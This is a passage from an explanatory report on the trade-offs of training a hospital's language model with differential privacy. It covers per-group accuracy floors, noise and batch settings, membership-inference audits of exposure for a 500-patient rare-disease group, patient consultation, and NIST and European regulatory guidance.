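| Pretraining with DP | Formal guarantee, usually per text sequence | None detected in VaultGemma | Large loss on rarely mentioned facts |
| DP only when fine-tuning on sensitive data | Formal guarantee for that data alone | Pretraining text can still leak | Loss mainly on what only the private data can teach |
| Removing duplicates | No formal guarantee | Less copying of widely repeated text | Can remove repetition that rare facts depend on |
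| Filtering personal data | No formal guarantee | Removes phone numbers and similar items | Can remove text about the group itself |
| Output filters | No formal guarantee | Block some copying but leave the model unchanged | Little direct effect |
| Leaving sensitive data out | Complete for the people left out | None of their text | The model may know little about them |
| Collecting more data from small groups | No formal guarantee, but each member stands out less | Less need to memorize any one case | Direct gain |

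Private fine-tuning is the natural starting point for the hospital. Private pretraining would protect the public text too, but VaultGemma shows how much that can reduce accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning teaches a model less about new topics than ordinary fine-tuning does, so the rare-disease patients benefit most if the public text already describes their disease well.

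A privacy guarantee for individual sequences gives little protection to text that appears in dozens of them, so removing duplicates complements it. If a home address appears on 60 identical web pages, keeping only one copy would leave its signal at about 2% of the noise, by the rough estimate for VaultGemma. But removing duplicates would also hide the history of a small town that 60 sites had copied from one another, and it would miss an address written differently on each page.

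The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, recommends several kinds of filtering in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Developers could skip websites whose structure means they contain certain kinds of data, then run syntax-based filters, which look for text in a recognizable format. Such a filter can find a card number, but not the combination of a village, an age and a rare disease that identifies one person. Skipping every patient forum would protect the people who write there, but would also remove much of what a model could learn about their illnesses.

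The EDPB also suggests replacing some or all real data with synthetic data. NIST warns that attackers may still learn about real people from synthetic data if the developer generated it without differential privacy.

An output filter blocks model answers that match known private text. It can help when users reach the model only through a service the developer controls. Anyone who has the model's parameters can run it without the filter.

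Leaving out all 500 rare-disease notes would prevent them from leaking, but the model would then have to rely on public text about the disease. Leaving out only the most recognizable notes would work less well, because the onion effect would make other notes easier to detect.

More notes from the group can help with all three aims. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* derives, under simplifying assumptions, that one member's effect on a non-private model's answers is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so doubling the group halves that effect. Adding notes from new patients does not weaken anyone's formal privacy guarantee, whereas repeating existing notes does. But it puts more people's records at some risk, and a hospital may need partners to find 500 more people with a rare disease.

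### A floor for each group

The hospital should set a minimum quality for each group, because a rule that only limits the gaps between groups would accept a model that fails everyone equally. It should do this before training, because later it will be tempted to choose the measure that looks best. Demelius and colleagues list several definitions of fairness, such as flagging equal shares of two groups or missing equal shares of true cases, some of which are mutually exclusive. For specialist suggestions, missed cases matter most, so one minimum could be that the model flags at least 80% of the rare-disease patients who need a specialist. Another could be that it does at most 3 points worse for them than the tool the hospital would otherwise use.

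Checking whether the model meets the floor also requires patients. If the hospital tests on 100 rare-disease patients, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The model would have to flag about 87 of the 100 for the hospital to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 80%. Taking those 100 patients out of the training notes would cut the group's signal by a fifth, but the hospital could instead test on patients who arrive later.

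The hospital can then train at several budgets and choose the smallest ε whose model meets every floor. Comparing these models with a non-private baseline shows whether privacy caused a failure. Training several models uses up privacy budget, however, because models trained at ε = 1, 3 and 8 have a combined ε of up to 12. Settings copied from a non-private model also carry information about the private data, and Demelius and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to account for the budget properly. The hospital could run most trials on public medical text and use its own notes only for the last few runs.

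If the model misses the accuracy floor at every acceptable ε, the hospital can look for more notes or have doctors review every rare-disease patient without the model. If it instead raised ε until the model passed, the accuracy target would determine the privacy limit.

### Batch size, noise and steps for the patient notes

Suppose the hospital starts with batches of 2,000 notes, a noise multiplier of σ = 1 and 1,000 steps (20 passes through the data). Each batch holds about 10 rare-disease notes, so in one step the group's signal is at most 10 times the noise. With batches of 10,000, it would be at most 50 times the noise, but each note's chance of entering a batch would rise from 2% to 10%, which weakens its privacy.

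The privacy loss follows from a standard formula based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that adds up easily over many steps. For a sampling rate q and a whole number α greater than 1, the loss in one step is

r(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₖ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²))

where k runs from 0 to α and C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of α. After T steps,

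ε = T · r(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) + ln((α − 1)/α) − ln(α)/(α − 1)

The developer tries several values of α and keeps the smallest ε. The hospital has 100,000 patients, so δ should be well below 1 in 100,000, and 10⁻⁶ is reasonable. For the starting plan, α = 5 gives r = 0.00207. The first term is then 2.07 and the others total 2.83, so ε is about 4.9.

The table shows what happens when the hospital changes the plan. The last two columns give the largest possible ratio of the group's signal to the noise, in one step and over the whole run.

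| Plan | Batch | σ | Steps | Passes | ε | Limit per step | Limit over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 10 | 320 |
| Larger batch only | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 29 | 50 | 1,600 |
| Larger batch, more noise | 10,000 | 3.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 4.9 | 14 | 450 |
| Larger batch, fewer steps | 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 4.9 | 50 | 220 |
| Larger batch, some of both | 10,000 | 1.8 | 200 | 20 | 4.8 | 28 | 390 |
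| Strict budget | 2,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 110 |
| 500 more rare-disease notes | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 630 |

Most of the apparent fivefold gain from the larger batch comes from weaker privacy. To return to ε = 4.9 with 1,000 steps, the hospital has to raise σ to about 3.5, which lowers the limit per step from 50 to 14. That is still 40% better than the starting plan, but it takes five times as much computation. With the same 20 passes as before, the gain over the whole run is about a quarter.

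Keeping σ = 1 and cutting the number of steps is a poor option. The full formula allows only about 20 steps, not the 40 implied by the rule that ε grows with the sampling rate times the square root of the number of steps. This is partly because high and low privacy losses have less chance to average out in a short run. With 20 steps, the group's limit over the run falls below that of the starting plan, and the model may get too few updates to learn anything subtle.

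Collecting 500 more notes helps the group more than any change to training that keeps ε near 4.9. The strict budget matters because NIST describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that protects people well in most cases, though many real deployments use values up to 20. Choosing the strict budget would remove two thirds of the group's signal.

These are upper limits, and real notes about the same disease differ, so the true signal is weaker. The table also leaves out the bias from clipping, so the hospital still has to measure how well the finished model works for the group.

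### Measuring exposure by group

The hospital should report privacy risk by group as well as accuracy. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* describes one way to do this. The auditor trains comparison models with and without particular records, then builds a separate attack for each group using only that group's records. The risk score averages the share of training members the attack recognizes and the share of non-members it correctly rejects. A score of 50% means the attack does no better than guessing. The researchers repeated the audit 20 times and checked the results with two simpler attacks, since estimates for small groups can be unstable.

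A group counted as protected if its score was within 2 points of 50%. Because the score is an average, it can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker can identify 10 of the 500 rare-disease patients with certainty and has to guess about everyone else. The attack recognizes 51% of the members and rejects 50% of the non-members, so the score is 50.5% and the group passes. The hospital should therefore also report how many patients an attacker can detect while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

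Training many comparison models takes a lot of compute when the model is a large language model. A developer can use less by planting notes about invented rare-disease patients in the training data and checking whether the model can complete them. Ramesh and colleagues similarly used invented facts to measure how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact. The planted notes have to resemble real rare cases, because a test on typical notes would miss the patients most at risk.

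### Who should choose?

There is a strong case for asking the 500 patients whether a leaked diagnosis is worse than a late referral, because they face the worst of both harms. An engineer can calculate how σ affects the patients' signal, but has no special insight into which harm is worse. The patients may also know of harms that the hospital has missed.

The affected patients will not all agree. Members of a patient association may be more open about their diagnosis than people who have told nobody. A vote for ε = 8 would also weaken the guarantee for the other 99,500 patients, because the published ε applies to all 100,000. A patient who loses the vote can withdraw, but that leaves less data about the group and can make the remaining members easier to detect. One workable approach is for the hospital to set an upper limit on ε to protect everyone and let the affected patients choose among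 the models below it.

The Census Bureau's consultation on its 2020 privacy budget suggests how to run such a process. The Bureau released trial files with visible errors for real places, so critics could point to specific harms instead of arguing about ε in the abstract. It raised the budget after the consultation.

The process probably favoured accuracy, though. County officials can see a wrong population count, but residents cannot see that their records have become easier to reconstruct, so they have little reason to write in. A hospital that shows patients only accuracy figures would probably face the same pressure towards a larger ε. It should also show them the measured exposure for each option. It should let them help choose the accuracy target too, since the Bureau's target covered only the largest racial or ethnic group in each place.

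Checking results by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. The hospital's notes record diagnoses, but they may not record ethnicity, disability or first language, and collecting this information creates another sensitive file. If the training method needs no group labels, the hospital needs them only for test patients. It could ask those patients to volunteer the information, then store it separately and add noise to the published results. For 100 test patients, Laplace noise at ε = 1 would change the number of correct suggestions by 1 on average, which is small compared with the 8-point margin of error. Volunteers may differ from people who decline, so the results could still be misleading.

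### What official guidance covers

In the 2023 draft of its guidelines, NIST warns that differential privacy can magnify or create bias against small groups. In its example from one Massachusetts census district, the margin of error for the American Indian count at ε = 1 is larger than the count. NIST also presents classifiers that predict a person's type of housing, trained with ε between 0.02 and 0.1. They were much more accurate for the majority race than for all other races combined. The chart of these results has no non-private classifier for comparison, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from privacy.

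For statistics, NIST advises analysing large groups, which doesn't help much if someone needs to know about a small one. When NIST announced the final guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that developers must work out the balance for each use.

European guidance focuses on whether a model reveals personal data. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. An output filter could help with queries but not with direct extraction. Regulators decide case by case. PSCE's summary of the opinion, *Processing personal data in AI models*, lists differential privacy and testing against current extraction attacks among the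 measures they should consider.

A developer gains a lot if its model passes the anonymity test. The EDPB considers that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would not apply to running a truly anonymous model, even one trained on unlawfully processed data. Neither the opinion's executive summary nor the EDPB's announcement sets a value of ε or mentions unequal accuracy, so a model could pass the test and still work poorly for the rare-disease patients. If a model is not anonymous and its developer relies on "legitimate interest" as the legal basis, regulators weigh that interest against the effects on the people in the data. Poor service to a group might count as one of those effects, though the summary does not say so.

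The EDPB published two drafts in July 2026. *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the consultation on both ran until October 30 and that *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would replace a 2014 opinion. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that data may still count as personal if someone can pick out one person's record, connect it with other data or draw conclusions about that person. The last condition could be a problem for differential privacy, which limits what a person's own record reveals but allows inferences from patterns among many people. How serious the problem is will depend largely on how broadly regulators read that condition.

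In the web-scraping draft, "accuracy" refers to the personal data rather than the model. The EDPB recommends reliable sources, timestamps and checks before training. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that developers are more likely to satisfy the balancing test if they filter data, offer opt-outs and take measures against memorization. Developers who incidentally collect especially sensitive data, such as health information, need safeguards before, during and after training. The easiest way to comply may be to drop such data, which would also remove much of the text about people with rare diseases.

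Britain's Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative AI on October 8, 2026. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that they broadly match the EDPB's position but differ in their documentation requirements and treatment of especially sensitive data. A developer that trains on patients' notes from both Britain and the EU would have to check its safeguards against both sets of guidance.
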